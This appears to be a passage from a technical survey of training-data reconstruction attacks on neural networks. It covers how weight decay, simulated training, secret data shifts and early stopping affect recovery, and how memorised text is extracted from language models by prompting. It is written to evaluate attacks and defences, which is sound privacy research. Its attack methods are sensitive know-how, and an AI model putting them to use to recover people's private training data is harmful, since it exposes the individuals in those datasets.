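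### The balance between the loss and the penalty

Let $\ell_i$ be the loss on example $i$, which can be any differentiable function of the model's output on that example. With weight decay of strength $\rho$, training minimises

$$\sum_i \ell_i + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

Write $\ell_i'$ for the rate at which the loss on example $i$ changes with the model's output, and $g(x_i)$, as before, for the model's gradient at that example. The gradient of the total is $\sum_i \ell_i'\,g(x_i) + \rho\,\theta$. If training continues until this is zero, then

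$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i \ell_i'\, g(x_i).$$

This has the same form as the stationarity equation, with $-\ell_i'/\rho$ in place of $\lambda_i y_i$. The attacker does not need to know $\rho$ or which loss the developer used, because the coefficients are unknowns in the search. Buzaglo and colleagues ran the same search on networks trained with squared error and two other regression losses, and recovered large parts of the training sets.

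The original derivation required a homogeneous network that classifies every training example correctly and has trained long enough for its weights to approach a maximum-margin direction. The version with weight decay requires only a small gradient. Consistent with this, Buzaglo and colleagues reconstructed images from models that still misclassified some of their training examples, a case the maximum-margin theorem does not cover.

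The coefficients also help explain which examples leak. For the logistic loss, an example with score $q_i$ has the coefficient

$$\lambda_i = \frac{1}{\rho\,(1+e^{q_i})},$$

which is never exactly zero but shrinks quickly as the score rises. Among examples that the model classifies confidently, raising the score by 2 cuts the coefficient by a factor of about 7. The examples closest to the decision boundary therefore still dominate the sum. For the squared error, the coefficient is proportional to the model's error on the example, which fits the finding that the examples with the largest errors were the easiest to recover.

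Training never brings the gradient exactly to zero. The remaining gradient, divided by $\rho$, is the error in the attacker's equation. A very weak penalty therefore helps the attacker only if training runs for a very long time.

### What happens to the starting weights

Without weight decay, the weights at the end of training are the starting weights plus all the changes that the examples caused. A weights-only attacker does not know the starting weights, so they act as noise. Weight decay removes them. If each training step has size $\eta$, the starting weights $\theta_0$ shrink by a factor of $1-\eta\rho$ per step, and after $T$ steps their contribution to the final weights is

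$$(1-\eta\rho)^T\,\theta_0 \approx e^{-\eta\rho T}\,\theta_0 .$$

The effect of weight decay can be seen in a linear model with two weights and one training example, $(3,4)$ with label $+1$. The weights start at $(0.4,\,-0.3)$, at right angles to the example, and the logistic loss can only change them by multiples of $(3,4)$. After a million steps of size 0.01 without weight decay, the weights are about $(1.9,\,1.7)$, 11 degrees from the direction of the example. The loss is by then so flat that a hundred times more training would only reduce the angle to about 8 degrees. With weight decay of 0.001, a million steps bring the angle below a thousandth of a degree.

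Starting ten times closer to zero would also help the attacker, since the angle after a million steps without weight decay would then be about 1 degree. Haim and colleagues relied on this effect. The first layer's weights are usually drawn at random with a variance of about $1/d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. According to Buzaglo and colleagues, the earlier attack worked on networks that started with a variance of about $1/d^{1.5}$. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 numbers each, the typical starting weight is then about 7 times smaller than usual. In some experiments, Buzaglo and colleagues used a scale of 0.0001, about 180 times smaller than usual.

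They attribute the need for small starting weights to the speed of convergence. The maximum-margin theorem describes where the weights point after unlimited training. After a million steps, they may still be far from that direction, even when the loss has almost stopped changing. For diagonal linear networks, a much simpler architecture, earlier theorists had proved that smaller starting weights make convergence much faster.

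Few developers start training from such small weights, but many use weight decay, so the second finding made the attack much more realistic. A developer who drops weight decay as a defence should also avoid unusually small starting weights, or the original attack may work.

### Experiments with and without weight decay

Buzaglo and colleagues trained fully connected networks to sort CIFAR-10 pictures into two or ten classes, with 50 training pictures per class. They varied the strength of weight decay and counted the good reconstructions. For comparison, they trained two networks without weight decay, one from ordinary starting weights and one from very small ones. The network with ordinary starting weights yielded no good reconstructions. At some strengths of weight decay, the attack recovered significantly more pictures than it did from the network with very small starting weights, for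 both two and ten classes.

The increase did not appear at every penalty strength, and the derivation suggests why. If the penalty is too weak, the starting weights do not have time to decay. If it is too strong, it can outweigh the loss and shrink the whole network towards zero, leaving little information in the weights and making the model useless. The dangerous range lies between these extremes and depends on the step size and the length of training, so there is no single safe value of $\rho$.

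In the two-class networks, weight decay also put more training examples on the margin. Buzaglo and colleagues saw this when they plotted each example's reconstruction quality against its distance from the decision boundary. A likely reason is that the penalty keeps lowering all the scores, and training then raises the lowest ones most. This evens out the scores, so more examples are about equally close to the boundary. The attack works best on such examples, so weight decay would make more pictures recoverable as well as making the equation more accurate.

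The difference was sharpest for convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters. They satisfy the assumptions of the maximum-margin theorem, but Haim and colleagues had failed to reconstruct anything from them. Buzaglo and colleagues recovered recognisable pictures from a two-class convolutional network trained on 500 pictures, with weight decay of 0.001 and ordinary starting weights. Its first layer had 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a layer of 1,000 units. Each filter had only 27 weights, too few to hold a whole picture, so the attack must also have used the rest of the network.

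As the filters grew, the attack recovered fewer pictures, and for many intermediate sizes it recovered none. Recovery improved again as the filters approached the full 32 by 32 pixels. The counting argument does not explain this pattern, because a network with full-size filters has fewer than 300,000 weights for about 1.5 million unknowns, far fewer weights than the networks with intermediate filters, from which the attack recovered nothing. Buzaglo and colleagues do not explain the pattern either, and it could reflect the difficulty of the search more than any real protection.

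Oz and colleagues trained all their heads with weight decay of 0.08 or 0.16, so their advice to leave it out rests on these earlier experiments. The decay formula supports the advice. With their step size of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, a penalty of 0.08 shrinks the starting weights to about a three-thousandth of their original size, whereas without a penalty they would not shrink at all. But no one knows how many embeddings the attack would recover from a head trained without weight decay.

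A better attack might also work despite the random starting weights. These weights differ from one hidden unit to the next, while the same training examples affect many units. An attacker who treated the starting weights as noise of a known size might average much of it out, especially in a wide network. The failure of current attacks on models trained without weight decay is therefore weak evidence that the training data cannot be recovered.

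The attacker's equation does not hold as it stands for weights that feed a normalisation layer, which many large networks contain. These layers rescale another layer's outputs to a standard size, so doubling the weights that feed them leaves the network's output and the loss unchanged. The loss gradient therefore cannot offset weight decay's pull on the overall size of those weights, and the total gradient cannot be zero, as the equation requires, unless those weights are all zero. A small head on a frozen backbone often has no normalisation layers, so it can be fully exposed.

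### A threshold that weight decay does not move

*A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* reports a result that seems to conflict with these experiments. In random-features models trained on synthetic data with the squared error, even very strong weight decay did not noticeably change the reconstruction threshold of about $dn$ parameters.

The results are compatible because the attacks start from different knowledge. Let $F$ be the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of the training examples, $Y$ the list of labels and $p$ the number of parameters. With a penalty of strength $\rho$ added to the average squared error, the trained weights are

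$$\theta = F^\top (FF^\top + n\rho I)^{-1}\, Y .$$

For any $\rho$, $\theta$ is a weighted sum of the training examples' feature vectors, and $\rho$ affects only the coefficients. The attack searches for inputs whose feature vectors can be combined to give $\theta$, so it does not depend on the coefficients' values. Iurada and colleagues add that the entries of $FF^\top$ that matter grow in proportion to $p$, while the penalty term is only of order $n$. A fixed penalty therefore hardly changes even the coefficients in a large model.

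The formula also holds without weight decay ($\rho = 0$) if training starts from weights of zero, as in their analysis, because weight decay then has no unknown starting weights to remove. When Iurada and colleagues attacked ordinary networks, whose weights do not start at zero, they assumed that the attacker knew the last layer's starting weights and could subtract them. The attacker did not need the starting weights of the other layers.

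Weight decay therefore matters mainly to an attacker who lacks the starting weights, because it shrinks their contribution to the trained weights. An attacker who has the starting weights can subtract them instead. The attack of Loo and colleagues, which compares a network's starting and trained weights, does not need weight decay either.

### Attacks that simulate training

An attacker who has the starting weights can also try to repeat the training itself. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, built such an attack, which they call SimuDy. It works as follows:

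1. The attacker fills a dummy training set with random noise and assigns equal numbers of labels to each class.
2. The attacker trains a copy of the model on this set, beginning from the real starting weights.
3. The attacker compares the direction in which the copy's weights moved with the direction in which the real model's weights moved.
4. The attacker adjusts the dummy pictures to bring the two directions closer, with a small penalty for pictures that are not smooth, and returns to the second step.

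If the two models end up with the same weights, the dummy pictures should resemble the real ones. Comparing final weights avoids assuming that the weights have reached an equilibrium or that the gradients stay the same throughout training. The second assumption fails badly for deep networks. Tian and colleagues measured how closely an example's gradients align across stages of training, where 1 is perfect alignment. Fully connected networks scored at least 0.91, but a ResNet-18, a standard deep image classifier, scored 0.60.

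The table compares the average structural similarity between training pictures and their reconstructions for three attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Training pictures | Weights-only attack | Attack using fixed gradients | Simulated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 100 | 0.143 | 0.138 | 0.337 |
| ResNet-18 | 50 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.198 |
| ResNet-18 | 120 | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.120 |

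The weights-only attack comes from Buzaglo and colleagues, and the attack using fixed gradients comes from Loo and colleagues. Tian and colleagues judge that they recovered about 80 of the 120 pictures in the last row. That count is generous, because earlier work required a similarity of 0.4, more than three times the average here. However, they generated only as many reconstructions as there were training pictures, so they did not benefit from generating far more and picking the best matches.

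Tian and colleagues describe a training procedure without weight decay, and they acknowledge that its absence may have made the weights-only attack perform worse. The column for that attack therefore probably understates what it could do against models trained with weight decay. The last column shows an attack succeeding even though the models were trained without weight decay, the proposed defence.

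Dropping weight decay should not help against attacks that simulate training, because it leaves the attacker one fewer setting to guess. If a developer used weight decay, the attacker could add the same penalty to the simulated training and guess its strength, much as attackers already guess other settings. For a model trained in batches of 20 pictures, Tian and colleagues found that guessing a batch size of 12 or 32 worked about as well as using the true value once they had adjusted the step size to match. They chose the step size by running the attack briefly with several values and keeping those with the lowest error.

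The attacker does not need to know the exact size of the training set. For a model trained on 40 pictures, a dummy set of 60 recovered the originals and left 20 meaningless extras, which had much smaller gradients. A dummy set of 20 produced blends of several pictures. The error stayed about twice as high as in successful attacks, so an attacker could tell that the guess was too low.

The main obstacle to simulation is memory, because the attacker has to store the whole simulated training run. For 120 pictures, the attack took 15 hours and used 22 gigabytes on one consumer graphics card. A small head might be an easier target, because storing all 385,001 parameters of a 500-unit head at each of 10,000 steps would take about 15 gigabytes. Adjusting pictures through so many steps could still be difficult for other reasons.

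Starting weights are often easy to obtain. Tian and colleagues mainly attacked fine-tuned models, whose starting weights are often public. A new head usually starts from random weights, but developers often publish their training code with a fixed random seed, which an attacker could use to regenerate those weights. Keeping the seed and the early checkpoints secret does not reduce accuracy, and it can hinder an informed attacker too.

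### The cost in accuracy

Oz and colleagues measured how weight decay affected accuracy before choosing its strength for their heads. They tried values from about 0.0001 to 1 with each of four backbones on two tasks. In most cases, accuracy on new pictures rose until the penalty reached about 0.1 and fell from about 0.3. At their step size, a penalty of 0.0001 shrinks the starting weights by only 1% over 10,000 steps, so the weakest setting was close to training without weight decay. Accuracy was usually lower at that setting than at 0.1.

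The most accurate heads used weight-decay penalties in the range where the attack is known to succeed. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone may well choose a strength that exposes the training set. Dropping weight decay may reduce accuracy only slightly, however. The test sets held 1,000 and 1,687 pictures, so at 95% accuracy, chance can easily shift a result by a percentage point. Oz and colleagues also chose the strength on the same test pictures they used to report accuracy, which slightly favours the chosen settings.

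Weight decay did not significantly change the error on new images in Buzaglo and colleagues' two-class CIFAR-10 networks. Those networks were trained on only 100 images and classified poorly, so this is limited evidence that a useful model could do without weight decay.

In large modern networks, weight decay does more than limit overfitting. Where a normalisation layer cancels the size of the weights, shrinking them does not make the model simpler, but it does affect the speed of learning, because a step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more than large ones. Without weight decay the weights tend to grow, so each step changes the model less, though a developer might be able to compensate by changing the step size. Developers of large language models also commonly use weight decay when they train for only about one pass over the data, where overfitting is a minor concern.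 Switching it off without other changes could therefore make training less effective even when the model has plenty of data.

### Replacing weight decay with another method

A developer who drops weight decay may want another protection against overfitting. Dropout, which ignores a random share of a layer's inputs at each training step, is a common choice, but it can amount to weight decay under another name. Consider a linear model trained with the squared error, which keeps each input with probability $q$ and divides the inputs it keeps by $q$. Averaged over the random choices, the loss is

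$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\sum_j w_j^2 \sum_i x_{ij}^2 ,$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number in example $i$. The second term is a penalty on the squared weights. If the developer has standardised the embeddings, as Oz and colleagues did, the sum of $x_{ij}^2$ over the examples is $n-1$ for every $j$. The penalty is then exactly weight decay, and it removes the starting weights in the same way. The equivalence is not exact for a head with hidden units, where dropout's random noise might also hinder the attack. But it is a reason to test dropout before relying on it for privacy.

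Augmentation adds no penalty on the weights, so the starting weights remain part of the trained weights. It should therefore not create the exposure that weight decay does. Augmentation does not protect against an attacker who knows the starting weights.

Another possibility is to change the point towards which the penalty pulls. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, which every attacker knows. A penalty on the distance from the starting weights, $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, would give

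$$\theta = \theta_0 - \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i \ell_i'\,g(x_i),$$

so the starting weights would never fade. If they were random and secret, they would keep acting as noise against a weights-only attacker while the penalty still limited how far the model could move to fit its examples. Developers already use penalties of this kind in fine-tuning, but there the starting weights are often public and would hide nothing. For a head with secret starting weights the idea looks worth testing, though an attack that averages out random noise could weaken it.

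### Regularisation and data protection law

In the experiments, weight decay made training data easier to reconstruct, and it does not reliably hinder membership inference. This conflicts with privacy advice, which often recommends regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout, on the grounds that a model that overfits less also memorises less.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) wrote that a model trained on personal data is not anonymous if someone could obtain information about identifiable people in the training set by means "reasonably likely to be used". Such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, according to the EDPB, even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model's status under European data protection law does not depend on whether its developer used a particular training method, and the EDPB wants authorities to assess anonymity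 case by case.

France's data protection authority, CNIL, applies the same test. Its *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) says that a model falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation if such means can extract personal data from it, and gives developers a way to check.

This test is consistent with the experiments because it depends on what an attacker can extract. A developer or an authority would contradict the experiments by accepting weight decay as evidence of anonymity merely because it reduces overfitting. The computing time an attack needs also affects what is reasonably likely. One run of the weights-only attack on a network with two layers of 1,000 units took Buzaglo and colleagues about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor, and they typically made 100 runs, or about 33 hours in total. A developer who wants to claim that a small model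 is anonymous could feasibly run the attack on it, both with and without the starting weights.

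## When many training sets fit the same weights

When a developer runs the attack on a model, even convincing pictures may not be training examples. Refael and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, infinitely many sets of examples can satisfy the stationarity equation, and some of them are nothing like the real training set. They conclude that the attack works only for someone who already knows something about the data, such as the range of its pixel values. This suggests a fifth defence, shifting the training data by a secret amount to hide that knowledge.

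### Splitting and merging examples

An input's activation pattern is the list of ReLU units that are active on it. For inputs with the same pattern, the model's gradient is $g(x) = Ax + c$, with a fixed matrix $A$ and vector $c$. The gradient at a weighted average of two such inputs is therefore the same weighted average of their gradients.

It follows that two examples with the same label and pattern can merge into one. If their coefficients are $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the single example

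$$\frac{\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}$$

with coefficient $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$ contributes exactly as much to the weights as the pair did. The reverse also works. An example $x$ with coefficient $\lambda$ can split into $x + \alpha\nu$ and $x - \beta\nu$, for any direction $\nu$ and any positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that leave the pattern and the predicted class unchanged. The new coefficients are $\lambda\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\lambda\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. They add up to $\lambda$, and the two displacements cancel.

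For example, take a network with two hidden units and no biases. The units have incoming weights $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and outgoing weights $1$ and $-1$. The training set is $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$. Both examples have a score of 1, and the stationarity equation holds with both coefficients equal to 1. Only the first unit is active on $(1,0)$, and the gradient there, for that unit's two incoming weights and one outgoing weight, is $(1,0,1)$. Now replace $(1,0)$ with $(1,3)$ and $(1,-1)$, with coefficients $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$. Their gradients are $(1,3,1)$ and $(1,-1,1)$, and

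$$\tfrac14\,(1,3,1) + \tfrac34\,(1,-1,1) = (1,0,1).$$

The false examples fit the weights as well as the real one does. So do $(1,300)$ and $(1,-100)$ with the same coefficients.

This network's output is the first number of the input, so all these false examples also have a score of 1. Splitting $(1,0)$ into $(1.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$ also satisfies the equation, but gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. An attacker who required equal scores could reject that split, but the attack of Haim and colleagues does not require them.

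### How far away the false solutions can be

The false examples could move so far vertically because the training data have no vertical component, so the hidden units' weights have none either. In larger networks too, each unit's incoming weights are a weighted sum of margin examples. A direction at right angles to every example is therefore also at right angles to every unit's weights, and moving an input in that direction does not affect any unit. Refael and colleagues used this to prove a theorem about networks with one hidden layer that have converged exactly. If the training examples do not span the input space, then for any distance $r$ there is a false solution in which every example is more than $r$ away from every real one. All the false examples lie on the margin, so an attacker who knows the margin's value still cannot rule them out.

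The condition always holds when there are fewer examples than input dimensions. A set of 500 CIFAR-10 images leaves at least 2,572 of the 3,072 dimensions unused, and a set of 100 embeddings leaves at least 668 of 768 dimensions unused.

A weaker result covers data that span the space but hardly vary in some direction, and networks that have converged only approximately. Let $\nu$ be a direction of length 1 in which no example extends further than $\gamma$ from the origin, and let $\varepsilon$ be the error left in the stationarity equation. An example $x$ can then split along $\nu$ by any distance up to

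$$\min_j \frac{|w_j^\top x + b_j|}{\varepsilon + \gamma\,|v_j|\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

provided that the predicted class stays the same. Here $w_j$, $b_j$ and $v_j$ are the incoming weights, bias and outgoing weight of hidden unit $j$. The numerator measures how far the example is from switching that unit on or off. The permitted distance grows as $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ shrink, and has no limit if both reach zero.

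An attacker may also know how close the real examples lie to the margin, and splitting can move examples off it. Refael and colleagues showed that if $\gamma$ is zero, this shift is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$, so it would be hard to notice in a well-trained network.

However, an attacker may be able to undo these splits. In a well-converged network, the first-layer weights lie in the space spanned by the margin examples, and with enough different units they span all of it. The attacker can work out this space from the weights and project each candidate onto it, which removes any displacement at right angles to the space. In the example above, the space is the horizontal axis, and projecting $(1,3)$ onto it gives $(1,0)$, the real training example. Tansley and colleagues estimate the same space from the change in the first-layer weights. This also works if the starting weights have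 not faded, but the attacker must know those starting weights.

An attacker can also undo a split by merging all candidates that have the same label and activation pattern, since the two halves share both. This recovers the original example unless another training example shares its pattern, in which case the result is a blend of them. The false solutions that Refael and colleagues construct are therefore less of an obstacle than you would expect from their number, although others may be harder to undo.

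### Why other theorems find a single answer

Several proofs that training examples can be recovered are consistent with many training sets fitting the same weights, because these proofs assume that every example has the same known length. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* shows that, with enough parameters, candidates whose features span the right space must be close to real examples. Shen and colleagues proved that the equations determine the margin examples for some polynomial networks.

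This assumption rules out both operations. Points of equal length lie on a sphere, and a weighted average of two different points on a sphere always lies inside it. An example therefore cannot split into two others on the sphere, and merging two examples gives one that is too short. In the numerical example, $(1,3)$ has a length of about 3.2 instead of 1, so an attacker who knew the length would discard it.

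The uniqueness proofs also assume hidden units other than ReLUs. Splitting works because a ReLU network's gradient is affine within each activation pattern. The smooth, curved functions in the proofs have no such regions, so the gradient at a weighted average of examples differs from the weighted average of their gradients. With units that cube their inputs, only the scale of each example remains ambiguous, because doubling its length and dividing its coefficient by eight gives the same equations. Fixing the length of the examples removes this ambiguity.

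A known length seems to help with ReLU units too. Iurada and colleagues fixed the length in their experiments, most of which used ReLU units. When they searched for more examples than the training set contained, they recovered the whole set, and the extra candidates were duplicates of real examples rather than split halves. They have not proved that every exact solution of their search is the training set. They sometimes recovered photographic negatives, which are false solutions with the correct length, although a person would recognise these immediately.

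Ordinary pictures do not all have the same length, since a bright picture has larger pixel values than a dark one. But some developers scale every embedding to length 1 before training a head. This could help an attacker, because the uniqueness proofs require training inputs of equal length.

### Experiments with less prior knowledge

An attack will not necessarily find the false solutions that exist. To test whether it does, Refael and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on 500 random points on the unit sphere in 784 dimensions, labelled by the sign of the first coordinate. They trained it for 500,000 passes, to a loss of $10^{-7}$. They then started the attack from candidates on spheres of different radii, to represent attackers who know more or less about the data.

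Every run ended with an objective value between 330 and 332, but the quality of the reconstructions varied widely. The average distance between the five best reconstructions and the training set grew as the starting radius moved further from the true one. An attacker could not have used the objective to tell which run had come closest. However, the values are not close to zero, so the searches may all have stalled at a similar level instead of reaching the exact false solutions of the theorem. Computing the objective at the real training set would help to distinguish these explanations.

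Shen and colleagues saw a similar problem within single runs. When they attacked a network trained on 500 pictures, the objective kept falling while the reconstructions first improved and then got worse.

In the other experiment, Refael and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 classifier of Haim and colleagues. They shifted every pixel value by a constant and attacked without the usual penalty for values outside the permitted range. With a shift of 0.5, half the normal range of 0 to 1, the best reconstructions kept only vague features of a few training pictures and looked like averages of several. With a shift of 5, the attack failed completely.

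They did not retrain the network on shifted pictures. Instead, they subtracted $w_j^\top u$ from the bias of each first-layer unit, where $u$ is the shift, so that the network treats a shifted picture exactly as it had treated the original. They argue that training on shifted data from a suitably shifted start would lead to the same network, but ordinary gradient descent does not behave this way. In a converged network with one hidden layer, a unit's weights and bias are

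$$w = \sum_i c_i x_i, \qquad b = \sum_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ combines the coefficient, the label and the unit's outgoing weight, and is zero if the unit is inactive on example $i$. If every $x_i$ becomes $x_i + u$, the same coefficients give $w + bu$, so the weights have to change and not just the bias. The first layer of a deeper network has the same structure. In the edited network, the shifted training pictures therefore generally do not satisfy the stationarity equation, which may be part of the reason the attack failed. The experiment is weak evidence about a network that was actually trained on shifted data.

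### The secret shift as a defence

An attacker usually has the prior knowledge that these experiments removed. Pixel ranges are public, and Haim and colleagues used them both to choose starting values and to penalise pixel values outside the range. For a head on a public backbone, the attacker can run any photographs through the backbone to learn what typical embeddings look like. A secret shift would make this knowledge misleading. Refael and colleagues concede that the shift does not provably prevent reconstruction, because an attacker might infer the range of the data from the weights. They leave open whether this is possible.

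The formulas for $w$ and $b$ suggest that an attacker can estimate the shift when the network has biases and has converged well. Suppose that a unit is active on two pictures, with $c_1 = 0.6$ and $c_2 = -0.2$, and that one pixel has values 0.5 and 0.3 before a shift of 5. The bias is $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$, and the weight for that pixel is $0.6 \times 5.5 - 0.2 \times 5.3 = 2.24$. Dividing the weight by the bias gives 5.6, from which the attacker can infer that the data have moved by roughly 5. The ratio is unreliable for units with a bias near zero, but the attacker can combine ratios from hundreds of units and thousands of pixels.

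A constant shift is also a single number, so an attacker could guess it. At 20 minutes per run, about the time Buzaglo and colleagues needed for a network of this size, trying 200 values would take less than three days. A different secret shift for each pixel would prevent such guessing, but the attacker could treat those shifts as unknowns. For 500 pictures, that adds 3,072 unknowns to about 1.54 million, an increase of 0.2%.

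Keeping the shift secret is difficult because new pictures need the same shift before the model can classify them. A developer who publishes the model must also publish the shift or build it into the first-layer biases, where an attacker can look for it. The defence makes most sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, in case someone steals the weights but not the rest of the software.

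In principle, a shift does not reduce accuracy, because the biases can compensate for it. In practice, a large shift can make training slow or unstable, which is one reason developers usually centre their data. Adding 5 to all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture moves it by a distance of 277, while a typical picture is only about 14 from the average picture. The network would have to learn from small differences on top of a large constant. A shift of 0.5 would interfere less but would be easier to guess. Refael and colleagues edited an existing network, so their experiment does not measure the loss of accuracy.

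### Telling real reconstructions from false ones

Even if an attack recovers some real pictures, the attacker may not know which ones are real. Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, searched for pictures that would produce the given weights in training. They attacked a linear classifier and a network with 6,144 hidden units, both trained on CIFAR-10 pictures, and started the search from three kinds of image. The table shows the squared distance between the real weights and those the reconstructions produced.

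| Search started from | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| The real training pictures | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training pictures, or close likenesses |
| Other CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The same other pictures |

For the network with a hidden layer, noise reproduced the weights more closely than the real training pictures did, so a good fit to the weights is poor evidence that a picture is real.

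Runkel and colleagues found the same sensitivity in the attack of Buzaglo and colleagues. When the attack started from noise whose scale had not been tuned, at most three reconstructions resembled natural images. With the tuned scale, they picked out five plausible reconstructions. Four were among the ten closest matches to training pictures, but the other ranked 51st and did not resemble its nearest training picture. Nobody could have known which of the five was false without seeing the training set. Runkel and colleagues argue that this uncertainty preserves some privacy.

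An attacker can reduce the uncertainty by running the reconstruction from different starting points and looking for pictures that recur, since a false picture that only reflects its starting point should change with it. The clustering method of Oz and colleagues relies on this. An attacker who has a pool of possible training pictures can also test them with the membership inference attack in *ImpMIA*.

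In *Provable Privacy Attacks on Trained Shallow Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Vardi and Safran (2024) proved that an attacker can tell with high probability whether a given point was used to train a ReLU network with one hidden layer, if the training data are high-dimensional and nearly at right angles to each other. Random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the data that Refael and colleagues found hard to reconstruct from scratch may be open to this test. For single-number data, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that an attacker can draw up a finite list in which at least a fixed fraction of the entries are real training points.

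False reconstructions give people some deniability, but ordinary training does not limit how confident an attacker can become. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) proves that training with differential privacy limits this confidence by bounding the probability that a plausible reconstruction is a real training example. False reconstructions can also do harm, for example if someone wrongly concludes from one that a person was a patient at a certain clinic.

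### Longer training and early stopping

Refael and colleagues conclude from their theorems that training a network for longer makes it less vulnerable. As the error $\varepsilon$ in the stationarity equation shrinks, real examples can be split further without making the equation less accurate, so the guaranteed false solutions lie further from the real examples. Their experiments varied the attacker's prior knowledge, not the length of training, so they do not test this conclusion.

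Oz and colleagues did vary the length of training and found the opposite over the range they tested. Recovery from their DINO head rose after about 1,000 steps, began to level off at about 2,000, and showed no sign of declining up to 10,000.

The two findings concern different attackers. Longer training adds false solutions further away, but it also makes the real training set fit the equation more accurately. The extra false solutions matter most to an attacker with no idea what the data look like. Oz and colleagues tried different scales for the starting candidates, so their search could begin in roughly the right region. For an attacker who can do this, the more accurate fit appears to matter more. A larger $\varepsilon$ does not make the real data easier to identify, because the attacker must then accept any solution with an error of that size, which lets in other false solutions.

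Weight decay may explain the timing. With the weaker penalty that Oz and colleagues used, the starting weights would shrink to about 45% of their original size after 1,000 steps and 20% after 2,000, so the training examples' contributions would become clearer during this same period.

A developer should therefore not rely on longer training for protection. Stopping early looks more useful, but the usual rule, which ends training when accuracy on new data stops improving, would have stopped this head too late, because its accuracy was still rising at 10,000 steps. The developer would have to stop at around 1,000 steps instead, which would lower accuracy by about two percentage points. That loss would be acceptable for many uses, but the estimate comes from a single head on one task.

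The number of steps will differ for other models, because the speed of convergence depends on the step size, the weight decay and the data. A developer could save the weights at intervals during training, attack each saved version and release the last one from which the attack recovers nothing. The intermediate versions would have to stay private, since they would help an attacker who can simulate training.

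## Language models and image generators

Oz and colleagues proposed the four defences for classifiers. A classifier outputs only a class or a score, so an attacker has to solve for the training examples. Language models can output text from their training data, and image generators can output pictures from theirs. Attackers usually obtain this data by prompting, and researchers call this form of reconstruction "extraction". Smaller models and larger training sets reduce extraction, as they reduce reconstruction from classifiers, but dropping weight decay may make extraction worse.

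### Extraction by prompting

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Training raises the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. If these probabilities rise far enough for one passage, the model will complete it word for word when given the beginning. The standard test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix and compares the output with the suffix. For a suffix of tokens $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the probability of an exact match is

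$$\Pr(s_1 \mid \text{prefix}) \times \Pr(s_2 \mid \text{prefix}, s_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(s_T \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \dots, s_{T-1}).$$

Even if every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token suffix has a probability of only $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. A model that reliably produces a long suffix has therefore almost certainly memorised it. The attack does not use the stationarity equation, which assumes that training has come close to equilibrium. Large language models see most of their training text only a few times, so their training stops far from equilibrium.

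A match between a model's output and a text has to be long to count as evidence of memorisation. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a shorter match may just be a common phrase. Cooper was criticising *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. That paper counted every run of five matching words across 100 outputs per excerpt, and its prompts contained detailed summaries of the excerpts. Many of the matches could therefore be coincidences or come from the prompts. Wen and colleagues objected similarly to picking the best image reconstructions from a large surplus.

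Counting only exact matches underestimates how much text can be extracted. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 32 billion parameters on Wikipedia text. They could extract 1.42% of sequences exactly, and 2.57% when they allowed small differences.

The attacker also needs to know how the passage begins, and a longer prefix makes extraction much more likely to succeed. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a model with 6 billion parameters on a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages. They extracted 33% of the sample with 50-token prefixes and 65% with 450-token prefixes. They suggest that companies limit the length of prompts, but this does not help once the weights are public.

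A chatbot may have memorised its training text even if it does not reproduce it. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that were in its earlier training data.

### Larger models reproduce more text

Carlini and colleagues compared four models from the GPT-Neo family, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 825 gigabytes of text. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages they could extract by 19 percentage points. To check that the larger models were not simply better at guessing, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

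These shares are high because the test included many repeated passages. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the smallest model completed 4% and the largest 7%. Training data can also matter more than model size. A 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family reproduced less of the same text collection than the smallest GPT-Neo model. OPT's developers had removed duplicates and changed some of the sources, and Carlini and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible.

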